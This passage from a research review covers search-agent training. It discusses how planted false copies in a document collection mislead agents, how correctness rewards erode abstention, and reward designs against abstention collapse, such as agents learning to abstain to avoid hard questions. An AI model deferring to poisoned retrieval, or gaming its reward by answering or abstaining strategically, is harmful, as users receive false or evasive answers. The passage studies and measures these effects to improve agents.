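Yang and colleagues therefore retrained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe, under a prompt that allowed abstention. Two runs ended with switch rates between 63% and 69%. They also tested the released Search-R1 with the same prompt as Qwen, using a search engine that never returned a passage twice. Search-R1 switched on 66% of questions and Qwen on 60%. The prompt does not seem to explain the gap, but the gap is small.

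The effect also isn't universal. In further tests with eight planted copies, exact-match training raised the switch rate from 62.5% to 71.5% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 58.8% to 67.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, but the rate fell from 70.0% to 66.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. With a single planted copy, training lowered the rate on two of the three models (from 41.9% to 35.2% on Qwen2.5-7B). Each figure comes from one training run, and the two runs of the same recipe above differed by as much as six points, so changes of three or four points are very weak evidence. The paper's general claim that reinforcement learning amplifies deference to copies looks too strong, since the evidence supports it only for the Qwen models when there are many copies.

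The training looks better when measured by accuracy than by switch rate. With eight false copies in the collection, accuracy across all questions rose from 5.5% before exact-match training to 8.1% after it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3.8% to 9.8% for Llama. The switch rate can rise along with accuracy because a trained agent has more correct answers to lose.

### Finding the source and believing it

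The most informative result comes from splitting the questions by whether the agent ever retrieved the primary passage. These figures are for eight copies, on questions that each agent answered correctly in the unaltered collection:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | After exact-match training |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the primary passage | 20% | 31% |
| Switched, having retrieved it | 31% | 34% |
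| Switched, not having retrieved it | 70% | 82% |
| Switched overall (calculated from the rows above) | 62% | 67% |

Training made the agent better at reaching the source, which alone would have lowered the overall switch rate from about 62% to about 58%. But training also made the agent more likely to accept the copies when it missed the source, which added roughly nine points, so the overall rate rose. The same training run therefore produced transfer in one skill and damage in another, much as the two-parameter example in the theory allowed. The calculation is rough because the two agents initially answered different sets of questions correctly.

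Lost abstention may explain part of why the agent switched to the copied answer more often when it missed the source, but probably not all of it. An agent that won't abstain has to answer something, and the copies supply the only candidate. However, Yang and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty for wrong answers, and it still abstained on about a third of questions whose evidence they had removed. With eight copies present, that agent still switched 85% of the time when it missed the primary passage. They attribute the increased switching to the habit, already described, of stopping at the first passage that states an answer.

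The results with true copies fit that account. Eight copies of the right answer raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57% across the agents tested. With either true or false copies, Search-R1's searches fell from about 2.5 per question to 1.9.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents fail at acquiring evidence but weigh it well once they have it. The first claim is well supported. Once an agent had retrieved the primary passage, repetition no longer made it more likely to be misled. Across three agents, eight copies misled the agent 25–34% of the time, compared with 27–39% for one copy.

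The second half is more favorable than the data support. An agent that chooses the unsupported answer about a third of the time, even when it has the supported one in front of it, doesn't weigh evidence well by the standards of a human researcher. The forced-search tests are also evidence against it. When the team made Search-R1 run at least three searches, it reached the primary passage on about 30% of all questions, up from 14%, but answered only 11% correctly. An agent trained with the team's full remedy reached the passage slightly less often (26%) but answered 17% correctly, so something beyond reaching the passage must explain the difference in accuracy.

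In one session, the question was who wrote "The Story", a song performed by Brandi Carlile. The copies named Tim Hanseroth, while the article on the song credits Phil Hanseroth. Search-R1 ran a second search for Tim Hanseroth and found that he writes songs for Carlile. It treated this as confirmation, although it didn't show that he wrote this song.

### Abstention when the evidence is gone

For the questions in the other half of the experiment, Yang and colleagues hid every passage that gives the answer, so abstaining is correct. They searched the collection repeatedly for remaining passages that revealed the answer and discarded questions where they couldn't hide them all. The prompt allowed abstaining.

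Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of exact-match training, it abstained on 3% to 14%, depending on the run. Qwen2.5-3B's abstention rate fell from 36% to 5%. Llama-3.1-8B rarely abstained even before training, and its rate fell from 5% to 3%. The drop in abstention is far larger than the change in switch rates, and it is in the direction the theory predicts.

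However, the untrained model was not well calibrated about when to abstain. Every model in the comparison abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was intact. Exact-match training mostly removed a general tendency to abstain, only a small part of which was specific to questions with missing evidence. That general tendency still has some value when evidence is missing.

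The prompt also affects abstention. The released Search-R1 abstained on only 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions with its own prompt, but on 37% when the team offered it the option, compared with 49% for the untrained model in the same series of tests. The agent that the team trained under a prompt offering abstention abstained on only 1.4% after training. The group method can only discourage behaviour that the model tries, which may explain the contrast. Under Search-R1's official prompt, the model would seldom have tried abstaining during training, so training had little chance to discourage it. When a model is invited to abstain, does so and receives no reward, training directly discourages it from abstaining. If this explanation is right, a developer who mentions abstention in the prompt but scores it as zero does more harm than one who never mentions it.

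In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop with a different agent. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with ReSearch, a search agent that other researchers had trained from it with a correctness reward, on 80 answerable questions. "I don't know" responses fell from 15 (18.75%) to about 3 (3.65%), right answers rose from 33 (41.25%) to 41 (51.25%), and wrong answers rose from 32 to about 36. That is about two additional right answers for each additional wrong one. Some users would accept that exchange, but it looks much worse on questions whose evidence is missing, where every answer that replaces an abstention is wrong.

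The drop also occurs outside search. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. Some were mathematics problems with an essential condition removed, and others were factual, such as where all aliens are located. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets. On one set of word problems, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B refused 30% before the training and 8% after it.

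In one of their examples, one number is erased from a run of consecutive integers, and the task is to find it from the average of the rest. The original problem specified that the run starts at 1. The altered version doesn't, so many answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 integers, worked through the algebra, and confidently answered 37. The models had no search engine and could rely only on the text of the problem, so this is a different skill from noticing that a search has failed. But the reward had the same structure, and refusals became less frequent in the same way.

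There is therefore good causal evidence that short-answer rewards make models worse at abstaining. Controlled before-and-after tests found this effect in more than one model family and in two kinds of task, and a comparison of a released agent with its starting model also suggests it.

### Paying for abstention

Developers can try to restore abstention by adding training questions that the model should decline to answer. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. Refusals by Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1% to 73% on the researchers' own test of unanswerable mathematics, and from 1% to 94% on the unanswerable factual questions, although the training contained only mathematics. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by less than five points, but by up to ten on one small test. The smallest model, with 1.5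 billion parameters, changed its behavior little until the unanswerable share reached 30%.

The factual result is less impressive than it looks because all the factual questions in the test were unanswerable and all the answerable questions were mathematics. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that isn't a mathematics problem would have scored 100%. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the training data and found that about 13% of the altered problems weren't properly unanswerable.

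The same idea had inconsistent effects on search agents. Zhang and colleagues mixed unanswerable questions into the agents' training under an ordinary 0-or-1 reward. Agents trained from scratch abstained on 6% of test questions when 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, and on 52% when 30% were, while accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. Agents that had first imitated successful sessions abstained on only 2%, even at the highest share of unanswerable questions. This is probably because the imitated sessions contained no abstentions, so the agents rarely tried abstaining and rarely received the reward for it.

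Another option is to reward abstention itself, but agents can learn to overuse it. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained from scratch with a fixed abstention reward of 0.05 collapsed to 99.9% abstention. Liu, Yin and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they gave 0.5 for "I don't know" only if none of the agent's attempts at a question had succeeded. The agent learned to abstain to avoid difficult questions, and its accuracy improved less than it did with a plain reward.

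Zhang and colleagues respond by setting the reward separately for each question. They first let an ordinary agent attempt every training question several times and record *p*, the share of attempts that succeed. An abstention then earns

1 − *p*^γ

where γ (gamma), which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. Take a question that the agent gets right 30% of the time. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.70, more than the 0.30 that an attempt earns on average. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only about 0.21, and trying is the better bet. The lower setting deliberately favours effort, because abstaining is so much easier than searching.

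The reward for abstaining also changes during training. It falls if the agent abstains more often than the estimates of *p* imply it should, and in extreme cases it drops towards −1. The negative reward probably prevents the collapse, because in a group with no right answers it pushes the agent towards answering instead of abstaining.

With γ = 0.2, an agent that had first imitated 5,000 sessions reached a precision (the share of its given answers that are right) of 0.662, compared with 0.559 for the same agent trained without an abstention reward. Accuracy over all questions fell from 0.552 to 0.529. Per thousand questions, the agent gave about 23 fewer right answers and nearly 160 fewer wrong ones. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 did worse on both measures (precision 0.649, accuracy 0.488). Higher fixed rewards raised precision to as much as 0.750, but accuracy then dropped to 0.438. Training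 from scratch also no longer collapsed. The agent abstained on about a quarter of the questions and got 46% right.

Liu, Yin and colleagues solve the timing problem more simply. They mostly leave the abstention reward off while the agent is learning to search, and switch it on once accuracy on a validation set stops improving. Even then, they withhold it for questions on which the agent's attempts still produce many different answers, which they take as a sign that it hasn't finished exploring.

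Neither design includes questions whose evidence is known to be missing. Yang and colleagues tested the agent released by Zhang's team on Yang's deleted-evidence questions and found that it almost never abstained. In 60% of the sessions, it tried to run a fifth search after reaching the limit of four, which may have been too low for an agent trained with up to 20 turns. But even with eight searches, it abstained less than 1% of the time. This result might mean little on its own, but there is a stranger discrepancy. The agent abstained on about 1% of ordinary questions in these tests, while Zhang's team reported 19% for their best version.

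That gap suggests that some difference between the two set-ups, such as the prompt or the number of passages per search, suppressed the learned behaviour. The test therefore does little to show whether adaptive rewards work when evidence is missing.

### Training on altered collections

Yang and colleagues built their own remedy, EchoSpec, on the same alterations that they used for testing. Each training question comes with versions of the collection for which the correct output is known:

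| Change to the collection | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary passage | The original answer |
| Add copies of an unsupported false claim | The original answer |
| Add copies of an unsupported true claim | The original answer |
| Edit the primary passage to state a different answer | The new answer |
| Hide every passage that gives the answer | Abstention |

Each of the obvious shortcuts fails on part of the set. Following the majority fails when the copies are false, rejecting repeated claims fails when the copies are true, relying on memory fails when the primary passage has changed, and always answering fails when that passage is hidden.

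Training has two stages. In the first, called a warm-start, the agent learns to imitate research sessions produced by a larger model with 32 billion parameters. Without guidance, even the larger model switches to the false claim 63% of the time, so the team temporarily adds a note to its prompt naming the articles that lead to the answer. They keep a session only if it reaches the primary passage and the right answer, or if it abstains after at least three searches when the evidence is hidden. They reject any session that mentions the note or searches for an article before its title has appeared in the results. With the note deleted, the remaining 3,582 sessions look like the work of an agent that got past the copies without help.

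The second stage is reinforcement learning. A right answer earns 1 if the agent has retrieved the primary passage and 0.25 if it hasn't. A correct abstention earns 1, an unnecessary one earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *λ* = 0.1. Under the threshold rule from the theory, the agent should answer when its chance of being right is above 9% if it has the primary passage, and above 29% if it doesn't. The agent also gets a bonus for retrieving the primary passage and the articles that lead to it, whatever its final answer.

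Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the size of this penalty, as noted earlier, and a little algebra shows why. Take a group of *G* attempts with no right answers, in which *k* attempts abstain and earn 0 while the others each earn −*λ*. The mean is −*λ*(*G* − *k*)/*G*, so each abstention lies *λ*(*G* − *k*)/*G* above it. The standard deviation is *λ*√(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. Dividing one by the other gives an advantage of

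√((*G* − *k*)/*k*)

and *λ* has disappeared. When the team tried the standard method with *λ* = 0.1, agents were abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. They therefore subtract the mean and skip the division.

Other work has also found problems with dividing by the standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that the division pushes models that predict chance outcomes towards overconfidence, and that leaving it out keeps the training signal approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026), on forecasting agents, also drops the division but argues that it can make forecasts less confident as well as more confident. Overconfident forecasts and excessive abstention are opposite errors, so a developer can't correct for the division by always pushing the model towards more caution or always towards less.

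### What the remedy achieved

The results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs for the full remedy, were:

| Measure | Untrained | Exact-match training | Full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate, one false copy | 41.9% | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Switch rate, eight false copies | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Right answers with eight false copies | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstention, evidence hidden | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |
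| Precision on seven standard question sets | 41.1% | 37.2% | 47.1% |

The eight-copy switch rate also fell to about 30% on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. It stayed near that level when Yang and colleagues replaced the search engine with two others that the agents had never used, one of them a traditional keyword system.

Much of the remedy's gain depended on good demonstrations. With the warm-start alone, the switch rate was 47%. With reinforcement learning alone it was 69%, worse than with no training, presumably because the untrained model so rarely searches past the copies that there is nothing for the reward to reinforce. When the 7-billion-parameter model imitated its own sessions instead of the larger model's, the rate fell only to about 52%.

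With eight copies, the agent still adopts the false claim on more than a quarter of the questions it could otherwise answer, and it gets only about one question in six right. Its switch rate is 39% on copies written by a model it didn't encounter in training, compared with 19% on copies by the familiar writer. Almost all of this difference comes from cases where the agent misses the primary passage. In those cases, it abstains 31% of the time with familiar copies but only 15% with unfamiliar ones, so part of what it learned about abstaining depended on the copies' writing style.

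Qwen2.5-7B is still poor at choosing when to abstain. It abstains on 38% of questions when the evidence is hidden and 28% when it is intact, a gap no larger than the largest among untrained models. Llama does much better, abstaining on 53% and 25% respectively. On ordinary questions, it also tended to decline the harder ones. An exact-match agent trained from the same model got 52% right on the questions that the EchoSpec agent answered, but only 20% on those it declined.

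TrustRAG, a filter that groups similar search results and discards suspicious clusters, cut the untrained model's eight-copy switch rate to 23%, lower than EchoSpec's 29%. But the model answered only 9% of questions correctly, because removing the false copies doesn't retrieve the article they displaced. In the Flannery example, the filter removed the copies and the model abstained, although it could still have found the article on Hearst. With the filter, the trained agent had a switch rate of 13% and answered 19% of questions correctly.

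### How much evidence weighing a key can capture

The test most relevant to verifiability bias is a less prominent one, in which Yang and colleagues set the penalty for wrong answers to zero and kept everything else the same. The eight-copy switch rate hardly moved, at 29%, while abstention on hidden evidence fell to 21%. This was a single run, but it suggests that the two problems have separate causes. The scoring rule accounts for much of the loss of abstention. How easily copies mislead the agent depends more on what it practises on, and a reward that a program can check was enough to reduce this problem once the practice collections contained misleading copies.

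Training with checkable answers can therefore cover more kinds of evidence weighing than the usual question sets do. A developer who controls the documents knows which pages are copies, which passage supports the claim and whether the answer is there, and can use each of these facts as an answer key. The agent can then receive a verifiable reward for preferring one supported statement to eight unsupported ones, for accepting a corrected source over its memorized answer, or for reporting that the evidence is missing.

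A developer could probably go further than these experiments did. Suppose the collection contains two invented minimum-wage studies that differ only in sampling error. One finds that employment falls by 2%, with a standard error of 1 point, and the other finds no change, with a standard error of 2 points. The usual statistical method weights each study by one over the square of its standard error, which gives weights of 1 and 0.25 and a combined estimate of −1.6%. A program can check that number, and it could also check whether the agent noticed that ten news articles in the collection all described the first study and so added nothing to its weight.

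The key exists only because the developer decided in advance why the studies would differ. Real minimum-wage studies differ in much more than sampling error, and economists disagree about how much each difference should count. EchoSpec's central lesson is to look for the passage that supports a claim, but that doesn't settle such disputes, since the original study may itself be flawed. The tests also don't show how the trained agents would fare on the live web, where, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, rankings change, sites manipulate them and sources may be compromised. Untrained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters switched at almost the same rate (61% and 63%), so a modest increase in size didn't help by itself. The effect of a much larger increase is unknown, because nobody in these studies trained or tested a search agent near the size of the leading commercial ones.

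## Whether training on short answers improves long reports

The altered-Wikipedia experiments tested agents on questions with short answers, but many users want reports. Published results on reports seem to contradict each other. Shao and colleagues write that reinforcement learning on short answers "does not extend to realistic long-form tasks", and their agent, DR Tulu, outscored every open agent trained that way. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, then trained an agent only on short-answer questions and tested it on the same four report benchmarks as DR Tulu. It averaged 64.2 out of 100, compared with 65.6 for DR Tulu and 50.0 for the model they started from.

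"Short-answer training" can mean training an agent on questions that have short answers, or training it to write short answers. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these as the same thing.

### The benchmark comparison

All four benchmarks require long answers, which a judge model scores against rubrics that people wrote or checked. ScholarQA and ResearchQA draw on scholarly literature, HealthBench covers healthcare, and DeepResearch Bench covers general subjects. HealthBench deducts points for harmful statements, so its scores can fall below zero. The last column below averages the scores on all the benchmarks except ScholarQA, where scores depend heavily on citations.

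| Agent | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average | Average without ScholarQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, no research training | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| WebExplorer (8B) | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch (30B) | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
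| DR Tulu (8B) | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 58.0 |
| SearchSwarm (30B) | 79.2 | 52.8 | 80.2 | 44.4 | 64.2 | 59.1 |

Search-R1 scored less than half as much as Qwen3-8B, which had no research training, but this does not establish that training made Search-R1 worse at writing reports. Search-R1 was built from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and Shao and colleagues give no score for that model before training. Search-R1 was also instructed during training to leave out detailed explanations, so a request for a full report went against its training.

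WebExplorer, a short-answer agent, is evidence to the contrary. It beat the untrained Qwen3-8B, which is the same size, by 12.5 points overall and by almost 22 when ScholarQA is excluded. Another short-answer agent, ASearcher, averaged only 10.3. Agents trained on broadly the same kind of question range from 10.3 to 50.0, so the kind of question can't explain most of the differences.

The underlying model probably explains some of these results. *QUEST* trained models of several sizes on the same data, and its 2-billion-parameter version competed with much larger systems on some fact-seeking tests but lagged far behind on reports. A weak starting model seems to hurt an agent's reports more than its short answers.

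The program around the model also makes a large difference to its scores. Qwen3-8B scored 33.3 on DeepResearch Bench with a simple retrieve-then-answer program, but 18.2 when it ran its own searches with DR Tulu's tools. The agent WebThinker, with the same parameters both times, averaged 28.9 in its default mode and 50.2 when a program led it through writing a report. It could evidently do much of what the benchmarks reward, but it didn't do so without that guidance.

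Citations distort the comparison further. According to Shao and colleagues, none of the earlier open agents produced citations, so they all scored zero for them on ScholarQA. None of these agents scored above 47 on that benchmark, as expected if citations carry about half the marks. The untrained Qwen3-8B, using DR Tulu's set-up, scored 57.2, higher than Tongyi DeepResearch, although it was far behind Tongyi on the other three benchmarks. A zero for citations is fair, since readers need to check claims, but it doesn't measure whether the agent found and understood good evidence.

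### Taking examples out of the training mix

Shao and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids most of these problems. Before reinforcement learning, DR Tulu learns to imitate about 16,000 research sessions produced by GPT-5, some with long answers to real users' open-ended questions and others with answers to short-answer questions. The team trained separate copies of the same starting model on all the sessions, only the long-form ones and only the short-form ones.

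Leaving out the long-form sessions substantially lowered scores on all report benchmarks. Leaving out the short-form sessions barely changed the report scores but clearly hurt short-answer performance, for example on 2Wiki, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The starting model, teacher and tools were the same throughout, so these results are much better evidence than the comparison of finished agents. Shao and colleagues conclude that short-form examples alone don't reliably transfer to open-ended research.

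That conclusion is reasonable, but it's narrower than the claim in the abstract. A drop relative to the full mix shows that short-form examples aren't enough. Finding out whether they help at all requires comparing the short-form version with the untrained model. The long-form sessions also differ from the short-form ones in both the question and the answer, so the experiment changed two things at once. An agent that imitates only brief answers never sees a long answer with citations.

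The speed of learning is a clue to which difference matters more. Training on just 5% of the sessions, or about 800, brought large gains on the report benchmarks, and those gains had mostly levelled off by half the data. Short-answer performance kept improving up to the full set. A model can learn from a few hundred examples to write organised paragraphs and attach a source to each claim, but it seems much less likely to learn from so few how to judge one study against another. Much of the early gain on reports therefore probably came from learning the format.

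### Short questions with long answers

SearchSwarm taught that format without any open-ended questions. Its main agent divides a question into parts and hands them to subagents, which are fresh copies of the same model. Each subagent receives a written brief, searches on its own and returns a short report with its sources. This keeps raw search results out of the main agent's limited context window. The main agent compares the reports, can check them against the cited pages, and writes the final answer.

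The training questions came from two public short-answer datasets. Lan and colleagues had existing models work through them under detailed instructions, and kept a main agent's session only if its final answer was correct. They also removed sessions that repeated identical searches, misused a tool or cited sources that didn't exist. They then trained Tongyi DeepResearch to imitate the remaining sessions, with no reinforcement learning of their own.

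The instructions required a comprehensive explanation with in-text citations even when the question asked for a name or a number. For the cup-final question, the agent would answer "83rd minute", explain how the clues lead to George Reader, Southampton and the 1976 final, and cite a page for each step. SearchSwarm used the answer key to select which sessions to keep, but the agent learned from the whole text, including explanations that had not been checked against the key. The quality of those explanations depended on the models that wrote them, so part of SearchSwarm's success may come from these teacher models rather than its questions.

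Some of the sessions also gave the main agent practice with unreliable sources. For part of the data, Lan and colleagues paired a stronger main agent with weaker subagents so that it had to check their work more carefully. The trained agent seems to have picked up the habit. On GAIA, a set of practical short-answer tasks, 26.4% of the main agent's actions opened a page and only 11.1% ran a search, because it tended to follow the links in its subagents' reports. Short-answer questions were enough to produce this limited form of evidence weighing.

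The same filter works against stating uncertainty. Lan and colleagues write in their formal description of the task that an answer should reflect uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. But they kept only sessions in which the agent reached the right answer, so they would have discarded a session in which the agent searched well and concluded that the evidence didn't settle the question.

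### The gain without ScholarQA

SearchSwarm scored 14.2 points higher than Tongyi DeepResearch on average, but the gains were uneven: 32.7 points on ScholarQA, 13.5 on ResearchQA, 6.6 on HealthBench and 3.8 on DeepResearch Bench. ScholarQA accounted for 58% of the total gain. If citations carry half the marks on ScholarQA, everything else is worth at most 50 points, so at least 29 of SearchSwarm's 79.2 points must have come from citations, which earned Tongyi none.

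Even without ScholarQA, training on short-answer questions raised the agent's average on the remaining three benchmarks from 51.2 to 59.1. That roughly matches DR Tulu, which was trained on reports and averages 58.0 on the same benchmarks.

Those 8 points warrant caution. Lan and colleagues used samples of 200 questions for HealthBench and ResearchQA. Assuming scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of a 200-question average is 30/√200, or about 2.1 points. The 13.5-point gain on ResearchQA is too large to be sampling error, but the 4.5-point lead over DR Tulu on the same benchmark is borderline. Lan and colleagues' scores for Tongyi match those in Shao's table to the last decimal on all four benchmarks, so they apparently reused those scores instead of testing both agents on the same sample with the same tools.

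Delegation may also account for part of the gain, because subagents let SearchSwarm search more per question. On short-answer tests, Lan and colleagues switched delegation off for a fair comparison. SearchSwarm then got 52.0% right on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.5% for Tongyi, so training had improved the model itself. With delegation, it scored 68.1% on the full benchmark. Lan and colleagues don't report a test without delegation for long reports, so the 8-point gain on reports could come from a better model, more searching or both.

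The two kinds of training may also not have been equally effective despite the near-equal final scores, because a larger model that starts with a higher score can reach the same final score through weaker training. DR Tulu started from an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 31.9 and gained almost 34 points. SearchSwarm started from a 30-billion-parameter research agent that averaged 50.0.

Lan and colleagues came close to settling whether training on short answers improves long reports. They trained a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on the same sessions. It had no earlier special training in deep search, and after training it scored 66.5% on the BrowseComp sample. But they tested it only on short answers. Scoring its reports before and after training would have been the most direct measurement of transfer available.

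Even with these reservations, *SearchSwarm* refutes a strong version of the claim that agents must practise on open-ended questions to write high-scoring reports. Its result is also compatible with Shao's, since agents learned to give brief answers from the short-form sessions in Shao's experiment and cited explanations from those in *SearchSwarm*.

### A short-answer agent as a teacher

*QUEST* compares Tongyi DeepResearch with QUEST-30B, an agent built from the same base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. QUEST-30B was trained on a mixture of open-ended tasks and objective tasks, whose outputs can be verified against evidence. Tongyi was better at finding obscure facts, scoring 43.4% on BrowseComp against QUEST-30B's 37.0%. QUEST-30B scored higher on two report benchmarks, with 45.3 against 40.5 on DeepResearch Bench and 74.1 against 56.3 on LiveResearchBench. *QUEST* attributes the pattern to the training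 data, since each agent did best on tasks like those it had trained on.

The source of QUEST's training sessions complicates that explanation. The team had Tongyi DeepResearch do the research, then used GPT-5.2 to polish the final reports and GPT-5-mini to insert citations. They kept an open-ended session if its report scored at least 0.475 on a scale where 0.5 means as good as a reference report. QUEST, the better report writer, therefore learned from research done by an agent trained on short answers. That agent's searching and reading must have been reasonably adequate for open-ended questions, and a good part of its weakness was probably in writing and citing.

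The same team trained a larger agent, starting from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Plain imitation made its reports worse than those of the untrained model, although it improved results on most of the objective tests. Reinforcement learning then raised the report scores substantially, with small losses on two objective tests. The mix of tasks can't explain this reversal, because open-ended tasks made up a smaller share in reinforcement learning (24%) than in imitation (28%).

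The method and the reward must have mattered more. During reinforcement learning, the agent earned rubric scores on open-ended tasks, so it was rewarded for writing better reports. During imitation, it copied an older and smaller model, which may have written worse reports than the agent already could. If so, copying that model caused the damage, and the result is weak evidence about short-answer questions.

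### From reports back to short answers

Transfer could also run the other way. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on long-form questions alone, with rubrics that changed during training, Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on three short-answer sets and found an average gain of 3.3 points:

| Short-answer test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning on reports | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
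| SimpleQA | 75.5 | 75.9 | +0.4 |
| 2Wiki | 66.5 | 68.9 | +2.4 |
| WebWalkerQA | 31.9 | 39.0 | +7.1 |

Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA. The other two tests used 1,000 questions each, so the change on SimpleQA was four questions, and the change on 2Wiki was only slightly larger than its standard error of about 2 points. The agent had also practised short answers during imitation. The result is good evidence that several weeks' worth of report practice doesn't necessarily erase short-answer skills and may improve some of them.

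*QUEST* reports a much worse result for DR Tulu on Mind2Web 2, a benchmark of 120 tasks with explicit requirements, in which the agent must support its answers with citations. DR Tulu succeeded on 1.6% of the tasks, or about two, compared with 16.7% for Tongyi DeepResearch. *QUEST* concludes that DR Tulu is good at reports but not at objective tasks.

Size may contribute to the gap, but persistence probably does too. In its own tests, DR Tulu could use its tools at most ten times per question, while agents built for hard short-answer questions search for far longer. Reports don't seem to need that much searching. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) tested another research agent and found that open-ended tasks usually converge within tens of steps, whereas tasks like BrowseComp's can exceed the model's context window. With at most ten tool calls, DR Tulu scored 45.4 on DeepResearch Bench, one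 point more than SearchSwarm, which uses subagents. Short-answer training is very good at teaching persistence, but persistence adds little to scores on these report benchmarks once an agent has covered the main points.

### Training on both kinds of question

Developers increasingly train agents on both short answers and long reports. *S1-DeepResearch* reports that its mixed training gave the best results among open models of similar size across 20 benchmarks. *MIRA* (2026) mixes sessions for illustrated reports with general search sessions to keep the agent's wider search skills. Huawei's cloud team trained the agent in *SearchArt* (2026) on search tasks, research tasks and questions modelled on real users' requests. It scored 70.06 on BrowseComp and 52.55 on DeepResearch Bench, so one agent can do well at both short answers and long reports.

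These scores don't show how much the mixture contributed. Different starting models and teachers again confound the comparison between *S1-DeepResearch* and other open models. The agent in *SearchArt* writes its reports through a separate procedure that plans an outline, drafts the chapters in parallel and joins them. WebThinker's 21-point jump shows how much such a procedure can add to a score.

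*WideSeek-R1* (2026) describes the kind of experiment needed, in which the same 4-billion-parameter model was trained on three datasets. The first had only "wide" tasks, which require gathering a broad range of information, the second had only "deep" questions from ASearcher's training data, and the third combined the two in equal parts. The model trained on the mixture did best on all three measures of accuracy. The paper suggests that wide tasks teach the main agent to coordinate its subagents, while deep questions teach the subagents to find information. The test scores items and rows against known answers, so it doesn't measure the quality of open-ended reports. It does show that training on one kind of checkable task is a poor substitute for training on another.

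### Putting the evidence together

A good report also requires connecting what different sources say, and short-answer training seems to improve this less than it improves searching. In *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger language model diagnose 1,000 failed sessions from several research agents. It linked 61.6% of the failures to poor understanding of long texts. In these cases, the agent typically made claims its evidence didn't support, or failed to connect facts from different pages even though it had retrieved everything it needed.

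The percentage is only a rough guide because it depends on one model's diagnosis. But the team also found that reinforcement learning on short answers only marginally improved performance on long-text tests, which in this report's terms is close to neglect. They suggest that most rewards go to short sessions, where the agent guesses well early and finds the answer quickly. Long sessions full of confusing evidence usually fail, so the agent rarely earns a reward for handling them well. The agents also see only search snippets and page summaries, so they have less text to sort through.

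Their remedy still checks answers against an answer key. They take sessions from an initial round of training, replace the snippets and summaries with the full pages, and ask the same questions again without search tools. The agent has to find the answer in 64,000 to 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) of relevant and irrelevant text. For sessions that failed, they add evidence from a successful attempt so the text contains the answer. They then return to ordinary search training. Compared with search training alone, the full procedure raised scores by about 7.3% in relative terms on three search benchmarks and 13.5% on three long-text benchmarks. The agent also opened more pages instead of relying on snippets.

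A verifiable reward can therefore train an agent to combine documents if the task requires it to read them. But the questions still have one right answer, and none of these benchmarks measured whether this training improved reports.

### What the report scores leave out

The evidence for transfer is strongest for search and coverage. Agents that practise finding obscure facts often bring more relevant material into a report, as the gains on ResearchQA suggest. Citation skills also transfer when the practice answers contain citations, but an agent won't learn to cite from a reward that checks only a name or a date.

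An agent can score higher on a benchmark without getting better at weighing conflicting sources. DeepResearch Bench scores comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well the report follows instructions. A minimum-wage report could describe many studies, organise them clearly and still give too much weight to a poor one. A judge might deduct marks for this under "insight", but the average score wouldn't show whether insight improved because the agent weighed the studies better or found more of them. An agent could also gain several points from better coverage while becoming less likely to say that the evidence is unclear. This matters because short-answer rewards can sharply reduce how often an agent declines to answer.

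Shao and colleagues did try a test that comes closer to scoring judgement. GeneticDiseasesQA has 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, and its criteria include the quality of the evidence and whether the report relates several sources to each other. The latter checks only that the report states how the sources relate, so a wrong statement could count. DR Tulu improved on the untrained Qwen3-8B on every measure, but the team excluded agents without traceable citations, which ruled out the open agents trained on short answers.

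### Separating the question from the answer

A better experiment would vary the question, the form of the answer and the training method separately. Existing agents cover only some of the combinations:

| Practice question | Practice answer | Training method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer | Brief answer | Reinforcement learning | Search-R1 |
| Short-answer | Brief answer | Imitation | DR Tulu's short-form version |
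| Short-answer | Cited explanation | Imitation | SearchSwarm |
| Short-answer | Cited explanation | Reinforcement learning with only the answer scored | Missing |
| Open-ended | Cited report | Imitation | DR Tulu's long-form version |
| Open-ended | Cited report | Reinforcement learning | DR Tulu, after imitation on both kinds |

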